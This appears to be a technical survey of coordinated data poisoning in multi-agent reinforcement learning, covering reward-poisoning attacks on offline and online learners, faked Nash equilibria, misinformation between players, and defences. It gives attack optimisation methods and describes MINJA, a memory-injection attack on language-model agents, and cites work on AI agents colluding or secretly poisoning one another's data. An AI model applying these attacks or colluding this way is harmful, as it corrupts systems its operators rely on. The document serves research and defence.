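# Coordinated data poisoning in multi-agent reinforcement learning and shared data sources

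## How learning agents depend on one another's data

Data poisoning means altering the data a machine-learning system learns from so that it learns something an attacker wants. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment, and each relies on data it did not produce, such as scores computed by someone else, positions reported by other agents, estimates sent by neighbours, and public news. Poisoning is coordinated when an attacker alters several of these inputs under one plan, or when several participants agree on what false information to give. Either way, the attack can steer the whole group to a joint behaviour that it would not have learned from unpoisoned data.

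Suppose three delivery robots serve the same few streets. They share a map, on which each robot marks the obstacles it meets. The depot gives the team a score for parcels that arrive on time, and a public service publishes traffic reports. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the positions of the robots, parcels and obstacles. In each state, every robot chooses an *action*, such as turning left or waiting. The *reward* is the number the robots receive in return, here the depot's score. A robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the robot learns by adjusting that rule to increase the total reward over time.

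### The Markov game

The standard model of such a group is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, in which several agents act in a shared, changing state and each receives its own reward. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes it as

$$G = (\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, \mathcal{T}, \{\mathcal{R}_i\}, \gamma, b_0).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of possible states and $\mathcal{A}_i$ the set of actions open to agent $i$. The transition rule $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action, meaning the actions of all the agents together. $\mathcal{R}_i(s,a,s')$ is agent $i$'s reward when joint action $a$ takes the state from $s$ to $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes,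 and $b_0$ is the distribution of starting states. If $\pi$ stands for the policies of all the agents, the return that agent $i$ can expect from state $s$ is

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathcal{R}_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

The superscript is $\pi$ rather than $\pi_i$ because each agent's return depends on every agent's policy. Whether the bridge is a good route for the first robot depends on how often the other two are already on it.

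If the other robots keep their policies fixed, the first robot faces an ordinary single-agent problem whose transition probabilities and rewards are averages over what the others do. Garrido-Merchán shows that this reduction is exact, and that its condition of fixed policies fails whenever the agents learn at the same time, because the averages then keep shifting. An attacker who corrupts what the second robot learns therefore also changes the problem the first robot has to solve, even if every entry in the first robot's own data is true.

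### Stable outcomes, good and bad

With one return per agent there is usually no joint policy that is best for everyone, so theorists look for stable ones. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies $\pi^*$ from which no single agent gains by departing alone:

$$V_i^{\pi_i^*,\,\pi_{-i}^*}(s) \ge V_i^{\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}^*}(s)$$

for every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$, where $-i$ means all the agents except $i$.

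A dominant strategy equilibrium asks for more: each agent's choice must be best whatever the others do. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a strict version for games with a fixed number of periods. It requires a margin $\iota > 0$:

$$Q_{i,h}^{\pi}\big(s, (\pi_{i,h}(s), a_{-i})\big) \ge Q_{i,h}^{\pi}\big(s, (a_i, a_{-i})\big) + \iota$$

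for every agent $i$, period $h$ and state $s$, every other action $a_i$ that the agent could take, and every combination $a_{-i}$ of actions by the others. $Q$ is the total reward that agent $i$ expects if the agents take the actions in the brackets now and follow $\pi$ afterwards. An equilibrium of this strict kind is unique if it exists. It is also a convenient target for an attacker, since an agent needs no theory about its colleagues to settle on it. It only has to avoid actions that are worse in every case.

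Two small games, with numbers from Garrido-Merchán, show the difference. In the first, two robots with separate scores meet at a narrow bridge, and each can give way or push ahead. If both give way, each gets 3 points. If one pushes and the other gives way, the one that pushes gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both push, each gets 1. Pushing earns a robot more whether the other gives way (5 instead of 3) or pushes (1 instead of 0), so "both push" is a dominant strategy equilibrium. It is also the only Nash equilibrium, although both robots would do better if both gave way.

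In the second game the robots share one score and must choose the same meeting point out of three. Meeting at the first is worth 10, at the second 6 and at the third 4. If one robot goes to the first point and the other to the second, the team loses 20; any other mismatch scores 0. All three meetings are Nash equilibria and no choice is dominant. If each robot learns while its partner is still choosing at random, the first point earns $(10-20+0)/3 = -3.33$ on average, the second $-4.67$ and the third $1.33$. Both robots therefore learn to prefer the third point without any false data, and the team scores 4 when it could have scored 10. In a game like this a bad outcome is already stable, so an attacker only needs to use false data to tip the agents towards it.

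### Whose rewards, whose records, whose network

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) classifies multi-agent learning by its rewards. In a fully cooperative system, all agents work for a common return. In a fully competitive one, the returns sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. Mixed systems have elements of both. The difference matters for poisoning because a false team score misleads every member that learns from it, while a participant in a competitive or mixed system may have its own incentive to share false data, even without an outside attacker.

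Systems also differ in when the data arrive. In *offline* learning, the agents learn from a fixed record of past play and gather no new data. Wu and colleagues model the record as a set of episodes, each listing the state, the joint action and the rewards in every period. An attacker with access to the record can edit all of it before any agent sees it. An agent may see only its own actions and rewards, everyone's actions but only its own rewards, or the whole record. Wu and colleagues study the second case, in which an agent cannot compare its rewards with those of other agents.

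In *online* learning, agents learn while they act, and their current policies determine which data they collect next. A false reward may lead a robot to avoid a bridge, and the robot then gathers no evidence that would correct the mistake. The attacker must choose each step of the attack without knowing what the agents will do next.

The last division concerns who holds the data together. A central server can collect everything during training even if each agent later acts alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cooperative systems in which a central trainer may see the whole state, while each agent has only its local observation when it acts. The alternative is a network of neighbours. In the model that Zhang and colleagues review, each agent keeps its own reward function and the team tries to maximise the average,

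$$\frac{R^1 + R^2 + \dots + R^N}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $R^i$ is agent $i$'s reward for the joint action. No robot can calculate this average from its own rewards alone, so robots exchange estimates with their neighbours. In consensus learning, each robot repeatedly averages its own estimates with theirs. Zhang and colleagues consider the absence of a controller a security advantage, because a controller that fails or is compromised takes down the whole system. But without a controller, there is no single place to compare all the reports, and every robot has to use other robots' numbers in its own estimates. Designers of both kinds of system try to limit the damage with robust aggregation, which combines reports so that a few false ones have little influence.

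### Two meanings of "coordinated"

In one kind of coordinated attack, an outsider alters the data of many agents according to a single plan. Wu and colleagues study an outsider who edits all the learners' rewards together to make them adopt a joint policy of the attacker's choosing, while trying to keep the attack cost (the total size of the changes) as low as possible. They note that earlier work on poisoning multi-agent learners had assumed an attacker who controls one of the learners. In the delivery robot example, the outsider would be someone who has broken into the depot's computer and rewrites the robots' scores, without any of the robots taking part in the attack.

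In the other kind, several participants collude by agreeing on what false data to send. For example, two of the three robots report the same imaginary roadblock, and the third takes the second report as confirmation of the first. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "collusion" more broadly, for unwanted cooperation in settings that are meant to be competitive, such as markets.

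Colluders differ in principle from Byzantine agents, a distributed computing term for participants that may send any message, including different false ones to different neighbours. Byzantine agents need not share a plan, but security analysts tend to assume they do. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) write that the usual worst-case assumption in cybersecurity is that all compromised machines collude and in effect belong to one very powerful adversary. They think a similar assumption may suit AI agents, and add that the coalition may grow as its members attack other agents or persuade them to join.

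On that assumption, the outsider and the colluders look much the same, because all the false data follows a single plan. But an outsider with access to the depot's records can change every robot's score, while colluding robots can change only the data they send, and the honest robots' reports contradict theirs. The colluders' advantage is that they are recognised members of the group and can adapt their false reports as the learning goes on. An outsider can sometimes gain the same position by registering many false participants, or Sybil identities.

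### Poisoning and false input at run time

A forged report can do harm without poisoning any training data. Suppose the robots finished training last month and no longer learn. A false traffic report sends them by the ring road today, and they go back to the bridge when the report disappears. The report is a run-time false input, which is false data that reaches an agent when it decides and changes the decision but not what the agent has learned. If someone had instead rewritten last year's scores so that the bridge looked slow, the robots would avoid it every day, even with accurate traffic reports, until somebody retrained them on clean data.

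Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguish training-time attacks, which they equate with data poisoning, from test-time attacks on agents already in use. In their example of a test-time attack, two agents must intercept a moving target together but fail because small changes to their observations make them see it in different places. They argue that systems in use are more exposed because attackers often cannot access the training process. The official American taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, likewise separates poisoning from evasion, which means deceiving a trained model with altered inputs. The OECD's summary notes that one of the taxonomy's five dimensions for classifying attacks is the stage of the system's life cycle at which they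 occur.

The line between a false run-time input and poisoned data is less clear for an agent that learns while it acts. It uses each observation to choose an action and then to update its policy, so one forged sensor reading is both. The line is also unclear for agents built on language models, which often store notes on past tasks and look them up later. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) uses "poisoning" for corrupting these notes as well as for corrupting training data. It covers MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues in which the attacker cannot write to the memory and only sends queries. These queries induce the agent to store malicious records, which it later retrieves when handling a victim's query. The injection worked in 98.2% of cases, and the agent's behaviour changed as the attacker intended in an average of 76.8% of trials. MINJA works like a false run-time input in that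 it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but the malicious records can still affect the agent after the attacker has left, as poisoned training data can.

The channels through which false data can enter differ in who can corrupt them and in how soon the harm shows.

| Channel | Among the robots | Who can corrupt it | When the damage appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Points from the depot | Anyone who can edit the record or the scoring system; a participant that misreports its own score | After the agents have learned from the false rewards, and until they relearn |
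| States | Positions and obstacles on the shared map | Anyone who can spoof a sensor; a participant that uploads false readings | At once in the agents' decisions; later as well if they are still learning |
| Estimates | A neighbour's figures for how good each route is | Any participant in the network, alone or with others; anyone who can alter messages in transit | Over successive rounds of exchange, during learning |
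| Training samples | Pooled driving logs and customer ratings | Any contributor, including one party with many accounts | After the next training run, sometimes only when a particular trigger occurs |
| Public feeds | Traffic reports | Anyone who can publish or edit an item | At once for agents that read the item; later if they store it or train on it |

A single compromised robot could feed false sensor data into a map shared by a whole fleet. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list this among the threats that the design of such systems makes possible, but they cite no incident.

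### How the subject took shape

Research on data poisoning began with single learners. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) cites a 2012 paper by Biggio and colleagues as evidence that even a small amount of poisoned data can seriously degrade a model, and describes reinforcement learning as especially exposed because it trains on sequences of interactions with an environment. Attacks on reinforcement learning multiplied from about 2019. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) reviews attacks that alter rewards, change an agent's action before it takes effect, or tamper with how the environment responds. In 2023, Wu and colleagues, and separately Liu and Lai, extended such attacks to groups of learners. In 2024, Ma and colleagues presented attacks on federated reinforcement learning, where many participants train a common model and a server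 combines their updates.

The idea of the Byzantine participant comes from work on fault-tolerant computing by Lamport and colleagues, who studied in 1982 how honest machines can reach agreement when some others send arbitrary messages. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues treat that work as a foundation, but point out that it was not designed for the threats posed by autonomous agents, particularly ones that communicate in ordinary language.

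The security of interacting AI agents became a named field at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023. Two long surveys have since covered it. Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguish three ways in which groups of agents fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven factors that make failure more likely, including weak multi-agent security. They note that agents that learn from their interactions can secretly poison one another's training data, and that a failing component may be hard to locate in a large system. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make the stronger general claim that agents that are each secure alone can form an insecure system. They deliberately focus their survey on threats that the structure of multi-agent systems allows but that few people have yet seen in practice. Measured effects are reported in narrower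 studies, most of which examine one channel at a time.

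## Rewriting the rewards in a shared record of past play

When agents learn from a fixed record of past play, an attacker can plan the whole attack in advance because nothing the agents do will change the data. Wu and colleagues treat this planning as an optimisation problem in which the attacker seeks the smallest change to the recorded rewards that makes every agent learn its part of the attacker's target policy. The attacker does not alter the recorded states and actions.

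### The attacker's linear programme

In the simplest case there is one state and one period, so each of the $K$ episodes in the record consists of a joint action $a^{(k)}$ and one reward $r_i^{(k)}$ for each of the $n$ agents. A dagger marks poisoned values. If joint action $a$ occurs $N(a)$ times, agent $i$ estimates its reward from $a$ by averaging the poisoned entries:

$$R_i^{\dagger}(a) = \frac{1}{N(a)} \sum_{k:\,a^{(k)}=a} r_i^{\dagger(k)}.$$

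The attacker then solves

$$\min_{r^{\dagger}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| r_i^{(k)} - r_i^{\dagger(k)} \right|$$

subject to

$$R_i^{\dagger}(\pi_i^{\dagger}, a_{-i}) \ge R_i^{\dagger}(a_i, a_{-i}) + \iota, \qquad -b \le r_i^{\dagger(k)} \le b.$$

The attacker minimises the attack cost subject to two constraints. The first constraint is the strict dominance condition from the previous section, applied to the agents' estimates. It must hold for every agent $i$, every alternative $a_i$ to the target action $\pi_i^{\dagger}$, and every $a_{-i}$. The second constraint keeps the poisoned rewards inside the range $[-b, b]$ that everyone knows to be possible.

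This is a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The absolute values fit this form once each is replaced by an extra variable that must be at least as large as the difference in either direction. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. A solution exists whenever $\iota \le 2b$, since the attacker can set the rewards for the target actions to $b$ and all others to $-b$. The attacker does not need to know which algorithm the agents use, and assumes only that they will play the dominant strategies if the data contain them.

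Each dominance constraint involves only one agent's rewards. Agent $i$ compares its own average rewards for two actions while holding the other agents' actions fixed. It has to see what the others did, but it can reach the conclusion the attacker intends without estimating their rewards.

Such a strong conclusion requires every joint action to appear in the record. Wu and colleagues prove that if even one is missing, there are learners on which the attack cannot work. Two extreme learners show why. An optimistic learner fills a gap in the data with the best possible reward, $b$. If the gap is an alternative to the target action, the target would have to earn at least $b + \iota$, which is out of range. A pessimistic learner fills the gap with $-b$, and if the gap belongs to the target action, no alternative can have a low enough reward. The attacker can only edit rewards already in the record,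 so it cannot change the values these learners fill in.

### Why separate attacks waste effort

An attacker might try to avoid the joint problem by using a known single-agent attack on each learner in turn. Wu and colleagues use a small game to show that this can lead the attacker to change rewards when no change is needed. The first number in each cell is the first player's reward.

| | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 |
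|---|---|---|
| First plays 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| First plays 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The attacker wants both players to play action 1. For the first player, action 1 earns 3 rather than 2 if the second player plays action 1, and 1 rather than 0 if the second plays action 2. The game is symmetric, so action 1 is already dominant for both players and the attacker doesn't need to change any rewards.

A single-agent method ignores the other player's choice. It pools the rewards for action 1, a mix of 3s and 1s, and the rewards for action 2, a mix of 2s and 0s. Which average is higher depends on how often each joint action occurs. Suppose the players chose the same action in 20 episodes, 10 for each action, and different actions in 180, 90 each way. Action 1 then averages 1.2 for each player and action 2 averages 1.8. To make action 1's average higher by 0.5, the attacker has to shift an average over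 100 records by 1.1, which means changing the rewards by a total of 110 for each player, or 220 for both.

The saving depends on what the agents can see. Agents that see only their own actions and rewards would pool the data in this way and learn action 2 from the unaltered record, even though action 1 dominates it. The joint attack is designed for agents that see everyone's actions.

### The price of mutual defection

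In the next game the attacker does have to pay. Two agents can each cooperate or defect:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| First defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is best for both agents, and neither gains by defecting alone. But mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches to cooperating while the other defects lowers its own reward from 1 to 0. The attacker wants mutual defection to be the only sensible outcome, with a margin of 0.5.

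If the other agent defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. That difference already exceeds the required margin of 0.5, so the attacker doesn't need to change these rewards. If the other agent cooperates, defecting earns 2 and cooperating earns 3, so the attacker has to close a gap of $3 - 2 + 0.5 = 1.5$ for each agent. It can lower the reward for mutual cooperation, raise the reward for defecting alone, or do some of each.

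With 100 records in every cell, lowering both agents' rewards for mutual cooperation from 3 to 1.5 requires a total change of $2 \times 100 \times 1.5 = 300$. Raising the lone defector's reward from 2 to 3.5 requires the same total, since it also changes 100 records per agent. If each lone-defection cell has only 10 records, however, the second method requires a total change of $2 \times 10 \times 1.5 = 30$. Agents that have learned to cooperate rarely defect alone, and the few episodes in which one does are their only evidence of what defection would bring. A history of successful cooperation can therefore reduce the change an attacker needs to make by a factor of ten.

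The same arithmetic applies to a well-meaning designer who wants to make cooperation dominant. With 10 records in each lone-defection cell, raising the lone cooperator's reward from 0 to 1.5 also requires a total change of 30. Wu and colleagues mention this use.

### Learners that distrust rare data

The figure of 30 assumes that agents take an average over 10 records as seriously as one over 100. More careful learners put an interval around each estimate. Its half-width $\rho(a)$ typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N(a)}$, and the learners may settle on any game whose rewards lie within the intervals. To be certain of the outcome, the attacker has to separate the intervals as well as the averages. The lowest plausible reward for the target action must exceed the highest plausible reward for any alternative:

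$$R_i^{\dagger}(\pi_i^{\dagger}, a_{-i}) - \rho(\pi_i^{\dagger}, a_{-i}) \ge R_i^{\dagger}(a_i, a_{-i}) + \rho(a_i, a_{-i}) + \iota.$$

Suppose $\rho = 1/\sqrt{N}$. The half-width is 0.1 for a cell with 100 records and about 0.32 for one with 10. The attacker now has to move the lone defector's reward by $1.5 + 0.1 + 0.32 = 1.92$ instead of 1.5, which raises the total change to the rewards from 30 to about 38. In the balanced record, where every half-width is 0.1, the total rises from 300 to 340. Caution increases this total by a larger proportion when the attacker exploits rare cells, but attacking those cells still takes far less total change because there are only a tenth as many records to alter.

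If the intervals are wide enough, the attack may require rewards outside the permitted range. Wu and colleagues prove that a solution exists for a game with $H$ periods if

$$\iota \le 2b - (H+1)\,\rho_h(s,a)$$

for every period $h$, state $s$ and joint action $a$. For a standard choice of interval, they convert this into a minimum number of records per cell:

$$N_h(s,a) \ge \frac{4b^2(H+1)^2 \log\left(H|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\delta\right)}{(2b-\iota)^2},$$

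where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and joint actions and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error. For the cooperation game with $b = 4$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 20 records per cell. More data thus helps guarantee that the attack is possible, although it also gives the attacker more entries to change.

The factor $H+1$ appears because uncertainty accumulates across periods. An agent's choice depends on what it expects to earn later, so the attacker works backwards from the last period. At each step, the attacker calculates the lowest and highest total reward across all plausible games, including uncertainty about which state comes next. It then requires the lowest total for the target action to exceed the highest total for every alternative by $\iota$. Wu and colleagues show that this larger problem is still a linear programme.

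### How much an attack can cost

For a game with a single period, Wu and colleagues sum up the attacker's work in a set of dominance gaps. The gap $d_i(a_{-i})$ is the amount by which agent $i$'s target action falls short when the others play $a_{-i}$, after allowing for the margin and the half-widths. It is zero if the action does not fall short. If $\Delta$ is the sum of the gaps over all agents, states and combinations of the others' actions (leaving aside a minor correction term), the minimum cost $C^*$ satisfies

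$$\underline{N}\,\Delta \le C^* \le \overline{N}\,\Delta,$$

where $\underline{N}$ and $\overline{N}$ are the numbers of records in the rarest and the commonest cell. In the cooperation game without intervals, $\Delta = 2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The bounds for the uneven record are therefore 30 and 300, and the cheap attack reaches the lower one. With several periods, the cost is at least that of poisoning the last period alone. It is at most the sum of the costs of poisoning each period separately, plus terms for later rewards and for the agents' uncertainty.

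Without any knowledge of the game, the bounds are much looser. If each agent has $A$ actions, then

$$0 \le C^* \le \overline{N} H |\mathcal{S}|\, n A^n \, 2b.$$

The lower bound applies when the target is already dominant. At the other end, Wu and colleagues construct games in which every recorded reward is the opposite of what the attacker needs, and show that the cost is then at least

$$\underline{N} H |\mathcal{S}|\, n A^{n-1} (2b + 2\rho + \iota).$$

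With two actions each, $nA^{n-1}$ is 4 for two agents and 5,120 for ten. Wu and colleagues attribute this exponential growth to assuming so little about the learners, since dominance has to hold against every combination of the others' actions. The growth protects large groups less than it appears to, because full coverage already requires at least $A^n$ records for each state and period, each with $n$ rewards, so the number of recorded rewards grows at the same rate as the bound. In these worst cases, the average change per recorded reward is about $(2b + 2\rho + \iota)/A$, however many agents there are. The need for full coverage is probably a greater obstacle to the attacker, because few real records of ten agents will contain every joint action.

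### Faking a Nash equilibrium

An attacker that settles for a Nash equilibrium needs much less data. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, study two-player zero-sum games, the fully competitive case, in which a single number $R$ (the first player's reward) describes each outcome. The target pair $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the only Nash equilibrium exactly when each player would strictly lose by departing from it alone. With a margin, the condition is

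$$R(a_1, \pi_2^{\dagger}) + \iota \le R(\pi_1^{\dagger}, \pi_2^{\dagger}) \le R(\pi_1^{\dagger}, a_2) - \iota$$

for every alternative $a_1$ and $a_2$. The condition involves only the row and the column of the table that contain the target. What happens when both players depart at once does not matter, and the record need not contain those cases.

This shortcut relies on the game being zero-sum. In the cooperation game, mutual defection and mutual cooperation were both strict Nash equilibria before the attack. The attacker changed the rewards by a total of 30 or 300 to remove the mutual cooperation equilibrium.

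Rock-paper-scissors shows how the two attacks differ in the data they need. Suppose the attacker wants both players to choose rock, and the record has five entries, one for each outcome in which at least one player chose rock. The dominance attack cannot work here because the record lacks four of the nine joint actions. To fake the Nash equilibrium with $\iota = 0.01$, the attacker changes two entries. The first player's reward for playing rock against paper goes from $-1$ to $0.01$, and its reward for playing paper against rock goes from $1$ to $-0.01$. Paper then no longer beats rock for either player, and the rewards have changed by 2.02 in total. A cruder attack, which moves the reward for each departure from the target to the limit of the range, changes them by 4.

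In a second experiment, each player chooses heads or tails. The rewards are random, between 0 and 1 when the choices match and between $-1$ and 0 when they differ. The target is heads for both. In the largest version, with 100 draws, the total change to the rewards averaged 99.47 for the Nash attack, 198.38 for the dominance attack and 250.46 for the crude one. The gap between the Nash and dominance attacks seems to come mainly from how each counts changes. On the average rewards, raising the reward for "heads against tails" by a little over 1 makes heads dominant for both players. But the dominance attack was designed for general games, so it makes and counts changes to each player's reward separately. The Nash attack's clearer advantage is that it tolerates gaps in the data.

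Wu and colleagues call the set of games that the learners might infer from the data the attacker's "theory of mind". The attack succeeds only if, after poisoning, the target is the unique equilibrium of every game in that set. This normally prevents an attacker from installing an equilibrium in which players randomise, because any small change in the rewards shifts the exact probabilities, and the learners' uncertainty always allows for such a change. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the attacker can make both players always choose rock but cannot make them choose it half the time.

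### Misinforming a player about its opponent

In all these attacks, somebody alters the rewards that the agents believe are their own. That may be impossible if an agent knows its own goals. McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inception*, consider a player that leaves its victim's rewards alone and lies about its own, for instance through false news. Their example is this game, in which the victim chooses the row and the attacker chooses the column:

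| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The victim, whose rewards are listed first, wants to play Down against Left and Up against Right. The attacker never has a reason to prefer Right. A victim that knows this expects Left and plays Down, which gives the victim 1 and the attacker 0. If the attacker convinces the victim that the attacker prefers Right, the victim plays Up, expecting 1. The attacker then plays Left and gets 5, its highest possible reward, while the victim gets 0.

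The lie works because the victim assumes its opponent is rational. If the false rewards make one of the attacker's actions dominant, the victim will expect that action with certainty. The attacker can therefore consider its own actions one at a time. For each, it works out how the victim would respond, then calculates its own best reply to that response, assuming the worst if the victim has several equally good options. It then falsifies the rewards so that the action leading to the highest reward looks dominant. For games with many states and periods, McMahan and colleagues repeat this calculation backwards from the last period and prove that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the game. This method finds the best lie among those that make one of the attacker's strategies look dominant, though a more elaborate lie might do better.

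A victim can protect itself by ignoring what it hears and choosing the strategy with the best guaranteed result. In the example, that means playing Up and Down with equal probability, which earns 0.5 on average whatever the attacker does. The victim gives up half of what it would earn against an honest opponent, and the attacker can still play Left for an average of 2.5, because only the attacker knows the victim's rewards.

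Misinformation is more limited than rewriting the record because it cannot make a player choose an action that is bad against everything the opponent might do. But it may be enough when a bad outcome is already stable. In the cooperation game, an outsider could convince each agent that defection is dominant for the other, and both would defect without any change to the recorded rewards.

### Defences

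Wu and colleagues knew of no defence for groups of offline learners when they published their attack in 2023. The simplest precaution is to check that the recorded rewards fall within the game's true range. The attack that changes the cooperation game's rewards least gives a lone defector 3.5, which is more than any true reward in that game. If the keeper of the record rejects rewards above 3, the attacker can raise the lone defector's reward only to 3 and must also lower the reward for mutual cooperation to 2.5. For the uneven record, the total change to the rewards then rises from 30 to $2 \times (10 \times 1 + 100 \times 0.5) = 120$.

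In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) study an attacker, or a legitimate administrator, that rewrites the payoff table using only values from a fixed scale, such as school grades. They point out that these values can be hard to detect, whereas strange values are easy to notice. The restriction rarely prevents the attack. In a general game, two different values are enough to make any joint action dominant, one for the target actions and a lower one for the alternatives. A zero-sum game needs three, because the target's value must lie strictly between the values that result when each player deviates. A fixed scale also simplifies the attacker's calculation. Because adjacent values are a definite distance apart, the algorithm needs no artificial margin and finds the exact minimum cost. Han and colleagues suggest that careful checks that catch small changes may raise the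 cost of an attack enough that it is no longer worthwhile.

Another approach is to accept that some of the data are false and limit the damage. Screening each cell for outliers will not do this, because the attacker can lower all 100 rewards for mutual cooperation by the same amount and leave no outliers. A robust learner needs to check cells against one another. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, assume that rewards and transitions depend linearly on $d$ known features, so that records of different actions inform the same estimates. They let an attacker replace any fraction $\epsilon$ of the records, and measure the damage by how much the two players together could still gain by departing from the learned policies. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee damage below an amount proportional to $Hd\epsilon$, where $H$ is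 the number of steps in the game. Their algorithms come close to that limit when the data cover all the features well. With thinner coverage, the guaranteed limit on damage generally scales with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ instead of $\epsilon$. If 9% of the records are false, this term rises from 0.09 to 0.3, before other factors. If coverage is thin and the learner does not know $\epsilon$ either, no method is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

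In 2026 the same group extended the approach to any number of agents. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, consider records without numerical rewards. Each record contains two episodes and a label for each agent showing which episode is better for it. The method first estimates every agent's rewards with a procedure that limits the influence of suspicious labels. It then calculates optimistic and pessimistic values for each joint policy, and chooses the policy with the smallest estimated Nash gap,

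$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i', \pi_{-i}}(s_0) - V_i^{\pi}(s_0) \right).$$

This gap is the sum of what each agent could gain in the starting state $s_0$ by departing alone from $\pi$. With $m$ records and good coverage of all features, the gap is at most of order $n\epsilon + n/\sqrt{m}$, ignoring slowly growing factors. If the data cover only one equilibrium and single-agent departures from it, $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ again replaces $\epsilon$.

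Finding the policy with the smallest gap takes impractically long in general games. Nika and colleagues therefore offer a faster version that aims for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which agents may coordinate through a shared signal and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. They have not yet implemented any of the algorithms or determined whether the $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ guarantee is the best possible.

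Work on single learners offers other approaches. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to provide certified guarantees for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. For agents that learn while they act, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies environments in which any successful attack requires a large amount of tampering with the rewards.

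Even a perfect guarantee on the Nash gap would not fully protect groups. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, so a small gap means that neither player has lost much. In the cooperation game, however, mutual defection has a Nash gap of zero under the true rewards, so a learner could meet the guarantee and still end up where the attacker wanted it, with each agent earning 1 instead of 3. To prevent that, a defence would also have to stop the attacker from influencing which equilibrium the agents learn, which none of these guarantees covers.

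## Corrupting rewards while the agents are learning

In the fixed record of the cooperation game, the attacker had to lower the rewards for 100 episodes of mutual cooperation because those episodes had already happened. When agents learn while they act, the attacker lowers the reward each time they cooperate, so they cooperate less often and there are soon few rewards left to lower. The linear programme of Wu and colleagues gave the total change to the rewards in advance, but an online attacker changes them round by round, so the question is how fast the total grows.

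Researchers usually call an online attack efficient if the total corruption of rewards over $T$ rounds grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average corruption per round falls towards zero. Most efficient attacks leave the rewards for the target behaviour alone and make all other behaviour look worse. The attacker then changes rewards only when the agents depart from the target, which they do less and less often.

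### Redesigning a game while it is played

Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, study a designer who can change the rewards before every round but is not a player. The mathematics is the same whether the designer is an attacker or a government that uses taxes and subsidies to improve the outcome for everyone.

Each player sees only its own reward and uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the difference between what a player earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the others. With a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per round falls towards zero.

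One of their examples is the volunteer's dilemma. Three players each decide whether to volunteer. If anyone does, the volunteers get 0 and each of the others gains 1. If nobody does, everyone loses 10. The designer wants all three to volunteer and changes the rewards as follows.

| Other volunteers | Volunteer, before | Abstain, before | Volunteer, after | Abstain, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2/3 |
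| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 2/3 | −10 |

Volunteering now beats abstaining by at least 2/3 whatever the others do, and the reward when all three volunteer is unchanged. Because each abstention adds at least 2/3 to a player's regret, a player with a total regret of $R$ can abstain at most $1.5R$ times. For a standard algorithm called EXP3.P, regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so the number of abstentions and the designer's total cost do too. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, all three players volunteered in 60% of rounds, at an average cost of 0.98 per round. Over 10 million rounds, they did so in 98% of rounds, at an average cost of 0.05.

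Ma and colleagues also simulate a malicious designer, a mafia boss who wants two prisoners to stay silent. On a scale of penalties from 1 to 5, the boss cuts the penalty for a betrayed prisoner from 5 to 1.5 and raises the betrayer's from 1 to 2.5. Both prisoners stayed silent in 85% of 10,000 rounds and in 99% of 10 million rounds.

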